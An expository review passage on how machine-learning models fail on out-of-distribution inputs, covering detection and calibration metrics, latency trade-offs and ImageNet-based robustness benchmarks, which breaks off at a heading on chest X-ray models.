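# Machine learning on unusual inputs: failure, detection, and the trade-off between speed and reliability

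## What counts as an unusual input, and how reliability and speed are measured

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. A developer chooses a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure changes them until the function's outputs match the examples. The resulting model may sort photographs into categories, estimate the risk of a disease from an X-ray or forecast tomorrow's temperature. Such models often do well on inputs that resemble their examples but badly on other inputs, and a bad output may look no different from a good one.

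Anyone who deploys a model therefore cares about reliability and speed as well as ordinary accuracy. A reliable system rarely makes errors and signals when one is likely. Speed matters because a late answer or warning may be worthless. In *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, a doctoral thesis at King's College London, Huang (2026) treats reliability and speed as competing aims. On this view, improving reliability often requires richer models or more computation per answer, and reducing computation often removes capacity needed for reliability. Whether this tendency holds in a given case depends on the kind of unusual input and how reliability is measured.

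### Training on one distribution

A probability distribution describes how often each possible input turns up, together with its correct answer. Write $p(x,y)$ for the distribution behind the training data, where $x$ is an input and $y$ its label, the correct answer. A loss function $\ell$ assigns a larger number to a worse output. Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

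$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

A classifier is a model that chooses among a fixed list of categories. Its loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

Developers test a trained model on examples held back from training. If these come from the same source as the training data, the model's score on them is a good estimate of its performance over $p$, and ten thousand examples are usually enough to measure a classifier's accuracy to within a percentage point. But two models could give identical answers wherever $p$ places any probability and different answers everywhere else. No test set from $p$, however large, can distinguish them, yet on inputs from some other distribution $q$ the first might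 always be right and the second always wrong. Any claim about $q$ therefore needs data from $q$ or an assumption that links $q$ to $p$. The usual assumption is that training, test and working data share one distribution. In their University of York survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) call this the "closed-world assumption" and observe that developers often make it for systems that will operate in an open world.

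A classifier's last step explains why its errors can look so assured. The network first computes one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, $z_1,\dots,z_K$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

With three classes (cat, dog, horse) and logits of 4, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, which sum to 1.01 because of rounding. The largest, 0.94, is the model's confidence in its answer. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so −6, −9 and −10 give the same probabilities. The probabilities must also sum to one over the listed classes, so softmax divides all the probability for a photograph of a lorry among cat, dog and horse, because "none of these" is not a class.

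### The kinds of unusual input

An in-distribution input comes from the training distribution, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. A distribution shift is a change between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for detectors of unfamiliar images, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of OOD in earlier work and proposed a strict one, under which a distribution is OOD if practically all its probability lies in regions where the training distribution has practically none. Pictures of cars are therefore OOD for a classifier of animals, but Zhang and colleagues class a blurred picture of a dog as a shifted in-distribution input because its correct label is still one of the classifier's labels. Much other work calls the blurred dog OOD as well, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without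 knowing which inputs the detector had to find.

Corrupted inputs are the simplest case, where the scene is ordinary but the recording of it is faulty, as when a camera produces blurred images. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a software module that assumes Celsius while the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit.

In a changed setting, the input is recorded accurately but the surroundings are different. For example, a vision model trained on daytime images may be used at night, or a car designed for American roads may be driven in Britain. Corruption and changes of setting are both forms of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes while the relation between an input and its correct label, $p(y\mid x)$, stays the same.

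A change in the mix of cases is harder to detect because every single input may look normal. Suppose a shadow on a scan is ten times as likely in patients with a disease as in patients without it. In a specialist clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, a patient with the shadow has about a 53% chance of having it. In a screening programme where one person in 200 has the disease, the chance is about 5%. A model trained in the clinic would therefore overstate the risk for people with the shadow roughly tenfold if it were used for screening. This is called label shift: the proportion of people with the disease, $p(y)$, changes, but the way scans look in people with and without it, $p(x\mid y)$, stays the same.

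A model may make errors on a rare subgroup even without distribution shift. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign that appears in only a handful of training images, so the model never learns it properly. Minimising average loss encourages such errors. If a subgroup makes up one example in a thousand, a model can fail on every member of it and still reach 99.9% accuracy. These inputs are anomalies, a term that covers rare or irregular inputs whether or not the training data contained a few like them.

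A model must extrapolate when an input value lies beyond the training range, such as rain heavier than its designers anticipated. Within that range, nearby examples constrain the output on both sides, but beyond it there are examples on only one side, and the output depends on whatever shape the fitted function happens to have there.

The last type is semantic shift, in which an input belongs to a wholly new class. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) contrasts a bicycle shown to a system that has no concept of one with familiar categories seen at night. It treats new categories and new appearances as separate axes, and an input can be unusual on either or both. A classifier has no correct label available for the bicycle, but it does have one for a familiar object at night, even though it may not choose it.

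The right response depends on the kind of unusual input. One can clean up a noisy image, discard a meaningless one, or collect new examples and retrain. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) therefore argues that labelling an input only as "unfamiliar" is too coarse. Unfamiliarity is also a poor measure of danger. Hodge and colleagues repeat an example of a ground robot whose camera data came from buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling is new to the robot but doesn't affect whether it will hit a wall. Familiar inputs can also be dangerous, when the meaning of a label changes while the inputs stay the same. This is called concept shift, and inspecting the inputs cannot reveal it.

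Adversarial inputs need separate treatment. Here someone has searched for an input that makes the model fail, typically by solving

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big),$$

that is, by looking for the small change $\delta$, no larger than $\varepsilon$, that raises the loss most. An attacker who knows the parameters can calculate how the loss responds to each pixel and adjust all of them together. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) lists adversarial examples under covariate shift, and they do change $p(x)$. But the error rate in fog is an average over foggy scenes, which one can estimate by collecting some, whereas an attack is a worst case selected against one particular model. If the defender adds a detector, the attacker can search again for an input that deceives both. Fog does not adapt. A good record on natural shifts is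 thus no evidence of safety against attack.

### What a system can do about one

A system can still answer an unusual input correctly, which researchers call robustness or OOD generalisation. This is the right aim for the blurred dog. The system can also detect that its answer may be wrong, which is the aim of OOD detection and well-founded confidence estimates. Or it can fall back to a safer option by handing the input to a person, passing it to another model, slowing down or stopping. Declining to answer is called abstention. A monitor, which is a component that checks a model's inputs or outputs, may trigger abstention.

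A system's fallback needs to be designed as carefully as its detection. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) show why with an ensemble (a group of models whose outputs are combined) for spotting AI-generated images. Its three detectors together produce five scores, each running from 0 for a real photograph to 1 for an AI-generated image. Originally, a detector that could not open a file returned 0.0, so every unreadable file counted as strong evidence of a real photograph. The developers replaced the zero with an explicit missing value, which the combining model could in principle handle, but its training data had contained no missing values. The pattern of missing scores was therefore itself an OOD input to that model. With four scores missing and the fifth pointing to a real photograph, the system reported a 99.85% probability that the image was AI-generated.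 Requiring scores from at least two different architectures before the system gives any verdict stops it from relying on a single surviving score, and needs no retraining. The evidence comes from one team's software and two small image collections, so it shows how such a fault can arise but not how often it does.

### Measuring detection

A detector computes a score $S(x)$ for how strange an input is and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold $\lambda$. A low threshold catches more OOD inputs and also flags more normal ones. The most common summary avoids choosing $\lambda$. It is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of normal inputs flagged as the threshold moves. As *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) explains, the area equals a probability:

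$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(S(x_{\text{OOD}}) > S(x_{\text{ID}})\big),$$

the chance that a random OOD input scores as stranger than a random in-distribution one. If two OOD inputs score 0.9 and 0.6 and three normal ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the OOD input is ahead in five of the six pairs and the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

A working detector needs a threshold, and FPR95 measures performance at a single one. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold $\lambda$ is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defined it this way, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still does. *Outlier Exposure* uses the same name for the reverse quantity, which is the share of normal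 inputs that raise a false alarm when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) criticizes the practice of citing papers that use the other definition without saying which version was computed. The two numbers can differ widely because they describe different points on the same curve.

Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how common OOD inputs are, and the usefulness of an alarm depends on it heavily. Take a stream of one million inputs, of which 1,000 are OOD, and a detector with an FPR95 of 30%. It misses 300 of the 1,000 and catches 700. It also flags 5% of the 999,000 normal inputs, which makes 49,950 false alarms. Of 50,650 alarms, 700 are real: about 1.4%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is OOD, the detector catches a share $t$ of them, and it flags a share $f$ of normal inputs, then Bayes' rule gives

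$$P(\text{OOD}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.07% for half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate. This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because they contain so many OOD inputs. *Outlier Exposure* used one for every five normal inputs, and at that ratio 74% of the same detector's alarms would be real. For this reason, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) recommended also reporting the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are real. That measure depends on the base rate in the test collection, which may be very different from the base rate in use.

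The same arithmetic had come up earlier in computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a small hypothetical installation that writes a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be genuine. Axelsson argued, based on studies of industrial plant operators, that the person on duty would have stopped paying attention by that point.

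How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. In the stream of a million inputs, the detector leaves 300 OOD inputs among 949,350 accepted ones, roughly a third of the original concentration, but diverts one input in twenty. That may be worthwhile if the diverted inputs go to a slower model, but the detector is useless if each alarm stops a production line. Hodge and colleagues make a similar point about safety-critical systems, where missing few OOD inputs may matter more than a high AUROC, but too many false alarms slow the system and reduce operators' trust in it. The measures can also rank detectors differently. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors for agents that learn by trial and error, found that the same detector scored best on both AUROC and the false-alarm rate at 95% detection for eight of nine kinds of anomaly, but not for the ninth. It recommends deciding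 first whether ranking, false alarms or the delay before detection has priority.

### Measuring confidence

A detector judges the input. Confidence concerns the answer, and the test of it is calibration: among all predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80% should be right. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures departures from this. In the form that Huang sets out, one sorts $N$ predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ of similar confidence and takes the weighted average gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

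$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Suppose a model makes 600 predictions at confidence 0.95, of which 90% are right, and 400 at confidence 0.70, of which 50% are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.20, and the ECE is $0.6\times0.05+0.4\times0.20=0.11$. The model is overconfident by 11 percentage points on average, mostly because of its less certain answers.

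The ECE has three limitations. It ignores the direction of the error, so the result would still be 0.11 if the second group had confidence 0.50 and accuracy 0.70, although underconfidence is often less harmful than overconfidence. An uninformative model can also score well. As Huang notes, a model that ignores its input and spreads its probability evenly over equally common classes is perfectly calibrated; with ten classes, it is right one time in ten. Finally, the ECE depends on the data used to measure it. A developer can correct confidence after training, using held-back examples, and obtain a low ECE that may not hold after the data shift.

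For a system that may abstain, the risk-coverage curve is more useful. Predictions are ranked by confidence and only the most confident are answered. The curve plots the error rate among the answered inputs (the risk) against the share of inputs answered (the coverage). In the example, answering all 1,000 inputs gives 60 errors in the first group and 200 in the second, a risk of 26% at full coverage. Answering only the 600 inputs in the first group lowers the risk to 10% at 60% coverage. The other 400 inputs must then be handled another way, and the curve doesn't include the time or money that takes.

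Only the order of the confidences affects the risk-coverage curve. If the model's confidences had been 0.90 and 0.50 instead of 0.95 and 0.70, its ECE would have been zero and the curve would have been the same. So rescaling confidences without changing their order can correct the probabilities without reducing the risk at any given coverage. An OOD input from a new class always counts as an error if the system answers it, so a model that gives such inputs high confidence has a higher risk at low coverage, where risk should be lowest.

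### Measuring speed

Latency is the time from input to output, and mean latency is its average. Tail latency is the time taken by the slowest few per cent of inputs, often given as the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of inputs finish. If 95 inputs in 100 take 20 milliseconds and five take 400, the mean is 39 milliseconds and the 99th percentile is 400. When a system uses extra computation on doubtful inputs, the slowest inputs are likely to include the unusual ones, so the mean is a poor measure of latency for the inputs that matter most.

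Throughput is the number of inputs a system completes per second, and it can improve while latency worsens. A processor that takes 10 milliseconds for one image handles 100 images a second. If it can process 32 together in 80 milliseconds, throughput rises to 400 a second, but every image now takes at least 80 milliseconds, plus the wait for the batch to fill. Batching suits an archive of old photographs, but it may not suit a robot that has to react quickly to each image.

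A hard deadline is a time after which an output counts as a failure, however accurate it is. Under a deadline, a more accurate model can be less reliable if it is slower. A model that is right 98% of the time but late on 5% of inputs, with lateness unrelated to difficulty, gives a correct answer in time for about 93% of inputs. A faster model that is right 95% of the time and never late does better. To guarantee that a model will meet a deadline, an engineer needs its worst-case execution time, which is an upper bound on how long the computation can take. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers on OOD detection give running times and that fewer still consider the worst case, so for many published detectors, it is unclear whether they could be used in a system with a deadline.

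Researchers often report the number of arithmetic operations a model performs because the count is the same on every machine, but it is an imperfect measure of time. A processor must also fetch the model's parameters from memory, which may take longer than the arithmetic. On a hypothetical chip that can perform 100 trillion operations and read one trillion bytes per second, a layer with a billion operations and 100 million bytes of parameters needs 0.01 milliseconds for the arithmetic and 0.1 milliseconds for the reading, so halving the operations would barely reduce the total time. Time also depends on how many operations can run in parallel, whether the hardware has a fast routine for them, and work outside the model, such as decoding an image.

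An unchanged operation count also doesn't guarantee unchanged answers. Software for graphics processors often fuses several steps into one to avoid trips to memory. In Singh and colleagues' image-detection system, a faulty fusion on Apple hardware made one detector return invalid numbers for every image, though the ordinary processor did the same computation correctly. The system filled in for the three missing scores without a warning, and it rated the same document's probability of being AI-generated as 1.00 on one run and 0.02 on another.

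## Image classifiers tested beyond ImageNet

Much of what researchers know about distribution shift comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, with about 1.28 million images for training and 50,000 for testing. Researchers gathered candidate images from sites such as Flickr and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to select those that showed the named category. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, gave the correct label as its first choice (its top-1 accuracy) for 56.5% of the test images. The best model of 2018 reached 82.9%. From 2019 onwards, several groups measured how much of that accuracy carried over to other images.

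### Collecting the test set again

The mildest shift is a new test set collected by the original method. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built such a set, ImageNetV2, with 10,000 images. They searched Flickr for photographs uploaded in about the same years as the originals and gave Mechanical Turk workers the original instructions. Every model they tested was less accurate on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

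Chance could not explain a fall of this size, since the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point. The results also count against overfitting to the test set. For almost a decade, developers had kept whichever designs scored best on the same 50,000 images, which might have favored models suited to those particular images. The newest models should then have lost the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than the old ones (AlexNet lost 12.5 points), and the ranking of the models barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, even though they had tried to match the old ones.

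Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced this to noisy measurements of selection frequency, the share of workers who agree that an image shows the named category. A high selection frequency usually means an easy image. Recht and colleagues had picked new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the old ones, but they had measured each with only about ten workers. Most raw Flickr images are less clear than ImageNet's, so a high measurement for one of them is more likely to be due to chance. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time, which look rigged even though they are fair.

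They also give a simple model of the bias. Let $p_1$ be the distribution of true selection frequencies in ImageNet and $p_F$ the one in the raw Flickr pool, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ setting the shape of $p_F$. If $n$ workers judge each image, the selected images follow the mixture

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_1 + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_F.$$

With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten workers, 29% of the selection is in effect a random draw from the pool. With 40 workers, it is 9%. Engstrom and colleagues measured again with 40 workers per image and found an average selection frequency of 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 points (±1.5) of an 11.7-point fall in accuracy remained unexplained. So ImageNetV2 is weak evidence that classifiers fail on fresh data of the same kind. A gap of under five points in selection frequency accounted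 for about eight points of accuracy, which is better evidence that classifiers' accuracy is sensitive to how clear the pictures are.

### Corrupted images

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, changed the images deliberately. Their test, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet test images, including noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The rules discourage training on these corruptions. Some corruptions hide more than others, so the score for corruption $c$ divides a model's error rates $E_{s,c}$, summed over the severities $s$, by those of AlexNet:

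$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

ResNet-50, a widely used later network, scored 76.7, so it made about a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images. But its error rate on clean images was also lower, at 23.9% against 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore computed a second score, subtracting each model's clean error before dividing. ResNet-50 scored 105.0 on this relative measure, which means that corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more than AlexNet's. Its advantage on the first score came from its higher accuracy on clean images.

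The larger DenseNet-161 did better than DenseNet-121, with a clean error of 22.9% rather than 25.6%, an mCE of 66.4 rather than 73.4 and a relative score of 84.6 rather than 92.8. Hendrycks and Dietterich add that making models smaller has the opposite effect, which is early evidence that faster models may be less reliable. Design also matters. The Multi-Scale Dense Network, designed to save computation, had a slightly higher clean error (24.6%) than ResNet-50 but a lower mCE (73.6).

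Hendrycks and Dietterich also made short sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame. When the scale changed gradually, the small network ResNet-18's predicted label changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar poses

Photographs of chairs on Flickr usually show the chair upright and in a room where chairs belong. ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-C keep this regularity, but *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) was designed to remove it. The team paid nearly 6,000 workers to photograph objects in their own homes, following random instructions. These specified one of 50 rotations for the object, one of three camera angles and one of four rooms. An animation on the worker's phone showed how to turn the object. The team kept 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs, covering 313 object categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

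Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet models, from AlexNet to the best of 2018, on the shared categories. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on the same categories in ImageNet, and ResNet-152 got only 29% of the images right. Seven people who named the objects in the scenes were right about 95% of the time, a figure Barbu and colleagues call preliminary.

Barbu and colleagues compared accuracy across the random settings to explain the fall. The gap between the best and worst setting was about 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for camera angle, and accuracy on the favourable settings alone was close to the ImageNet level. These gaps are probably inflated, because they ranked the settings separately within each category before averaging, and a category has only about 160 photographs. If a model's true accuracy were 29% against all four backgrounds, with 40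 photographs of each, the best background would still beat the worst by about 15 points by chance. Differences in difficulty between categories reduce this effect but do not remove it.

A retraining experiment gives stronger evidence that an unfamiliar style of photograph does not fully explain ObjectNet's difficulty. Training on eight images per category had raised accuracy by about 37 points on 11 other datasets. On ObjectNet, it raised ResNet-152's accuracy from 29% to 39%, and training on 64 images per category raised it only to 50%. ObjectNet is also not a neutral sample of the world, because it contains only movable indoor objects that are neither very large nor very small (*A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet*, 2020).

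### Texture and shape

A network that has learned the wrong features could do well on ImageNet and badly elsewhere. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) tested whether convolutional neural networks such as AlexNet and ResNet, which apply the same small filters all over an image, recognise objects by shape or by texture. Shape and texture indicate the same object in a normal photograph, so Geirhos and Michaelis created images in which they conflict, using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another. For an image with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, ResNet-50 gave a 63.9% probability to Indian elephant, 26.4% to indri (a kind of lemur) and 9.6% to black swan. Human observers tended to classify such images by shape.

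The preference for texture is not built into the architecture, since the same network learned to rely on shape when Geirhos and Michaelis trained it on a version of ImageNet with textures repainted so that they no longer predicted the label. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adding such images to normal training lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 69.3. Texture is thus a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not everywhere the model is used.

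*Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) argues that the conflicting images contain far more texture than shape, because style transfer covers the whole picture, including the background, while the shape is only an outline. Fading the background to white reduced ResNet-50's preference for texture proportionally. Making the object smaller also reduced it, as one would expect if texture grows with an object's area and shape only with its perimeter. The experiment therefore does not measure a fixed property of the network. The contrast with people remains, because they saw the same kind of image. The gain on ImageNet-C is harder to interpret, since repainted images also add variety to the training data, which might help whether or not the network learns shapes.

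### Accuracy on the line

Despite the falls, the new scores were easy to predict from the old ones. Recht and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNetV2 lay close to a straight line:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\times\text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2.$$

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) showed that models' accuracy after a distribution shift is often closely related to their ordinary accuracy. This was true for variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (a set of small images in ten categories), satellite pictures and wildlife photographs. When the two accuracies were plotted against each other for each shift, models with different architectures, amounts of training data and training times fell near the same line. If this always held, developers could ignore distribution shift when choosing between models, because the model with the best ordinary accuracy would also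 be the best after the shift.

Accuracy on familiar data does not always track accuracy on unfamiliar data. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some synthetic corruptions and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the relation can reverse when training labels contain errors and the inputs contain many features unrelated to the label. A model may use those features to fit the wrong labels, which can do little harm on familiar data but a lot once the features change. Subgroups of patients can also break the relation, as happens with chest X-rays.

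The line also provides a fairer way to judge a method that is supposed to make models robust. Any method that raises ordinary accuracy will usually raise shifted accuracy as well, so the interesting quantity is the gain beyond that. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) calls it effective robustness. If $\beta(a)$ is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a standard model with ordinary accuracy $a$, then

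$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{orig}}).$$

ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on ImageNet, so the line predicts $1.11\times78.3-20.2=66.7\%$ on ImageNetV2. It scored 67.0%, giving it an effective robustness of 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. An older, non-neural method scored 35.1% on ImageNet and 24.1% on ImageNetV2, where the same formula predicts 18.8%. Its apparent effective robustness of 5.3 points reflects the line's poor fit at low accuracies more than a robust method, since the formula predicts negative accuracy for any model below 18% on ImageNet. The 2020 study avoids this problem with a log-linear fit.

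A high effective robustness can also mislead because a training method can raise it while making the model worse on both tests. Suppose a new method lowers ResNet-152's score from 78.3% to 70% on ImageNet and from 67.0% to 62% on ImageNetV2. The line predicts 57.5% for a model at 70%, so the model's effective robustness is 4.5 points. For this reason, the 2020 study also reports relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted test, which here is −5 points. None of the 204 models in its comparison had large values of both.

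### More data, or the same data as the test

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, seemed to break this pattern. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues described training it to match 400 million images from the internet with their captions. It classifies a picture by finding the category name that fits best. One version matched a standard ResNet-101's score of 76.2% on ImageNet without training on ImageNet's labelled examples. On ImageNetV2, where the line predicts 64.4% for both, the ResNet scored 64.3% and CLIP scored 70.1%. On ObjectNet, the ResNet scored 32.6% and CLIP scored 72.3%.

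CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested the differences separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*. They varied the size of the training set, its diversity, the use of captions in training and in testing, and the loss function. Diversity accounted for most of the gain in robustness, and the other factors accounted for little or none. On this evidence, the remedy for distribution shift is to train on more diverse images.

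A model trained on much of the web may have seen the test conditions before. In *LAION-C* (2025), Li, Klein and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images, for the corruptions in ImageNet-C and easily found blur, noise, snow and compression damage. ImageNet-C is therefore out-of-distribution for a model trained on ImageNet but not for one trained on LAION. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested how much this matters by retraining CLIP on reduced versions of LAION. In 2023 they removed the images most similar to the test sets, and some scores fell but overall performance stayed high. In 2024 they separated natural photographs from drawings and other renditions, and found that a significant part of CLIP's success on a style depended on having seen examples of it in training. Exposure to similar images therefore explains some of CLIP's performance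 but not all of it, and the older tests cannot show how a web-trained model would handle something new.

### Distortions that are rare on the web

Li and colleagues built LAION-C to test this directly, using six artificial distortions that they expected to be very rare online. The distortions rebuild a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or as short vertical lines, shift strips of it, change its brightness in a checkerboard pattern, or cover it with geometric shapes or small patches of other photographs. Each distortion has five levels of intensity. The images are sorted into 16 broad categories, such as "bird" or "chair", which makes it practical to test people. By a standard measure of the distance between collections of images, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION, while ImageNet-C is about 40 from it.

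The participants were 19 students, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a category. Each student saw only two of the distortions, so the "best person" scores below belong to different people. The model is EVA, a large network that was the best of those tested. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

| Accuracy (%) | EVA | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
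| Mosaic | 48.8 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical lines | 53.6 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Displaced strips | 70.8 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Brightness checkerboard | 97.2 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Patches | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| All six | 67.5 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform people on unfamiliar distortions. ResNet-50 scored only 19.9%. But EVA's lead comes from the checkerboard and the two distortions that cover the object, while the best person did better on the other three. People and models also tended to fail on different images. At the highest intensity, the shapes and patches hide more than 90% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models then use what remains of the background. LAION-C keeps ImageNet's original backgrounds, so a model that relies on them can score well on it and badly on a test like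 ObjectNet.

Some of the six distortions may not have been new to the models. Developers trained EVA partly by hiding patches of images and having the network reconstruct what was missing, which resembles covering an object. Li and colleagues suggest that this training may explain EVA's lead, but the evidence is mixed. BEiT-v2, whose training also hid patches, scored 43.8% with patches but only 11.8% with shapes.

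When Li and colleagues further trained another large model on LAION-C's distortions, its accuracy on the strongest vertical-line distortion rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. This shows that the images were still recognisable. It also supports the concern about older tests, because a high score on a distortion may only reflect training on it.

The same results show that a smaller network can lose much more accuracy on unusual images than on ImageNet. Two CLIP models trained on LAION scored 85.4% and 88.6% on ImageNet but 36.4% and 57.3% on LAION-C, so the gap between them grew from 3.2 points to 20.9. The weaker model is smaller and divides each image into 144 patches instead of 576, so it does much less computation. A developer who compared the two on ImageNet alone would conclude that this saving sacrifices little accuracy. Li and colleagues also tested two general-purpose systems from 2024, GPT-4o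 (54.1%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (50.2%), but these are now too old to indicate how current systems would perform.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

All these tests need correct labels, but a developer who moves a model to a new setting often has only unlabelled images from it. Several methods try to predict accuracy from these unlabelled images. Average Thresholded Confidence starts with labelled images of the familiar kind. If the model is right on 80% of them, the method picks the confidence level that 80% of them exceed. If only 65% of the new images exceed that level, the predicted accuracy is 65%. Another method uses the agreement between models. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when models' accuracy on new images follows a line when plotted against their accuracy on familiar ones, the rate at which two models give the same answer follows a similar line. Developers can measure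 agreement without labels and use its line to predict accuracy.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. They called a method effective on a dataset if the rank correlation between the models' predicted and true performance was above 0.7 (1 is a perfect ordering, and −1 a reversed one). Nine of the ten methods were effective on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, which earlier studies had often used. Four were effective on ImageNet-C and five on ObjectNet. None was effective on wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations.

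The two methods described above did very well on ImageNetV2, with rank correlations of 0.99 and almost 1.00. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural images that an earlier model had misclassified, their correlations fell to 0.50 and 0.20. The agreement method scored −0.64 on Camelyon17, one of the datasets where Miller and colleagues had found accuracy to be less predictable. The method relies on that predictability, so it can fail when a developer most needs a warning. Rank correlation is also a lenient test, because it only measures whether a method puts the models in the right order. A method that overstated every model's accuracy by 20 points would still get a perfect score, so it could help a developer choose between models but not decide whether any of them is good enough to use.

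The methods did worst on subgroups for which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. In a collection of celebrity portraits, most of the blond people are women, and models tend to confidently label blond men as not blond. Methods that rely on confidence then predict high accuracy where it is low. Five of the methods worked about as well on single categories of another dataset as on the whole dataset, so small group size alone is not the problem. On chest X-rays of women who were ill, a group on which models do especially badly, the ten methods had an average correlation of −0.25.

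## Chest X-ray models moved between hospitals

The models that failed on blond men had learned to predict hair colour from signs of a person's sex. Such shortcuts depend on spurious correlations, which researchers define in different ways. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) quotes some who call a correlation spurious if it holds in training data but not in test data, and others who require it to lose its predictive power under distribution shift. Both definitions depend on whether the correlation lasts, but in medicine a lasting correlation can still be useless, as when a model recognises a disease by the treatment for it.

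### Recognising the hospital

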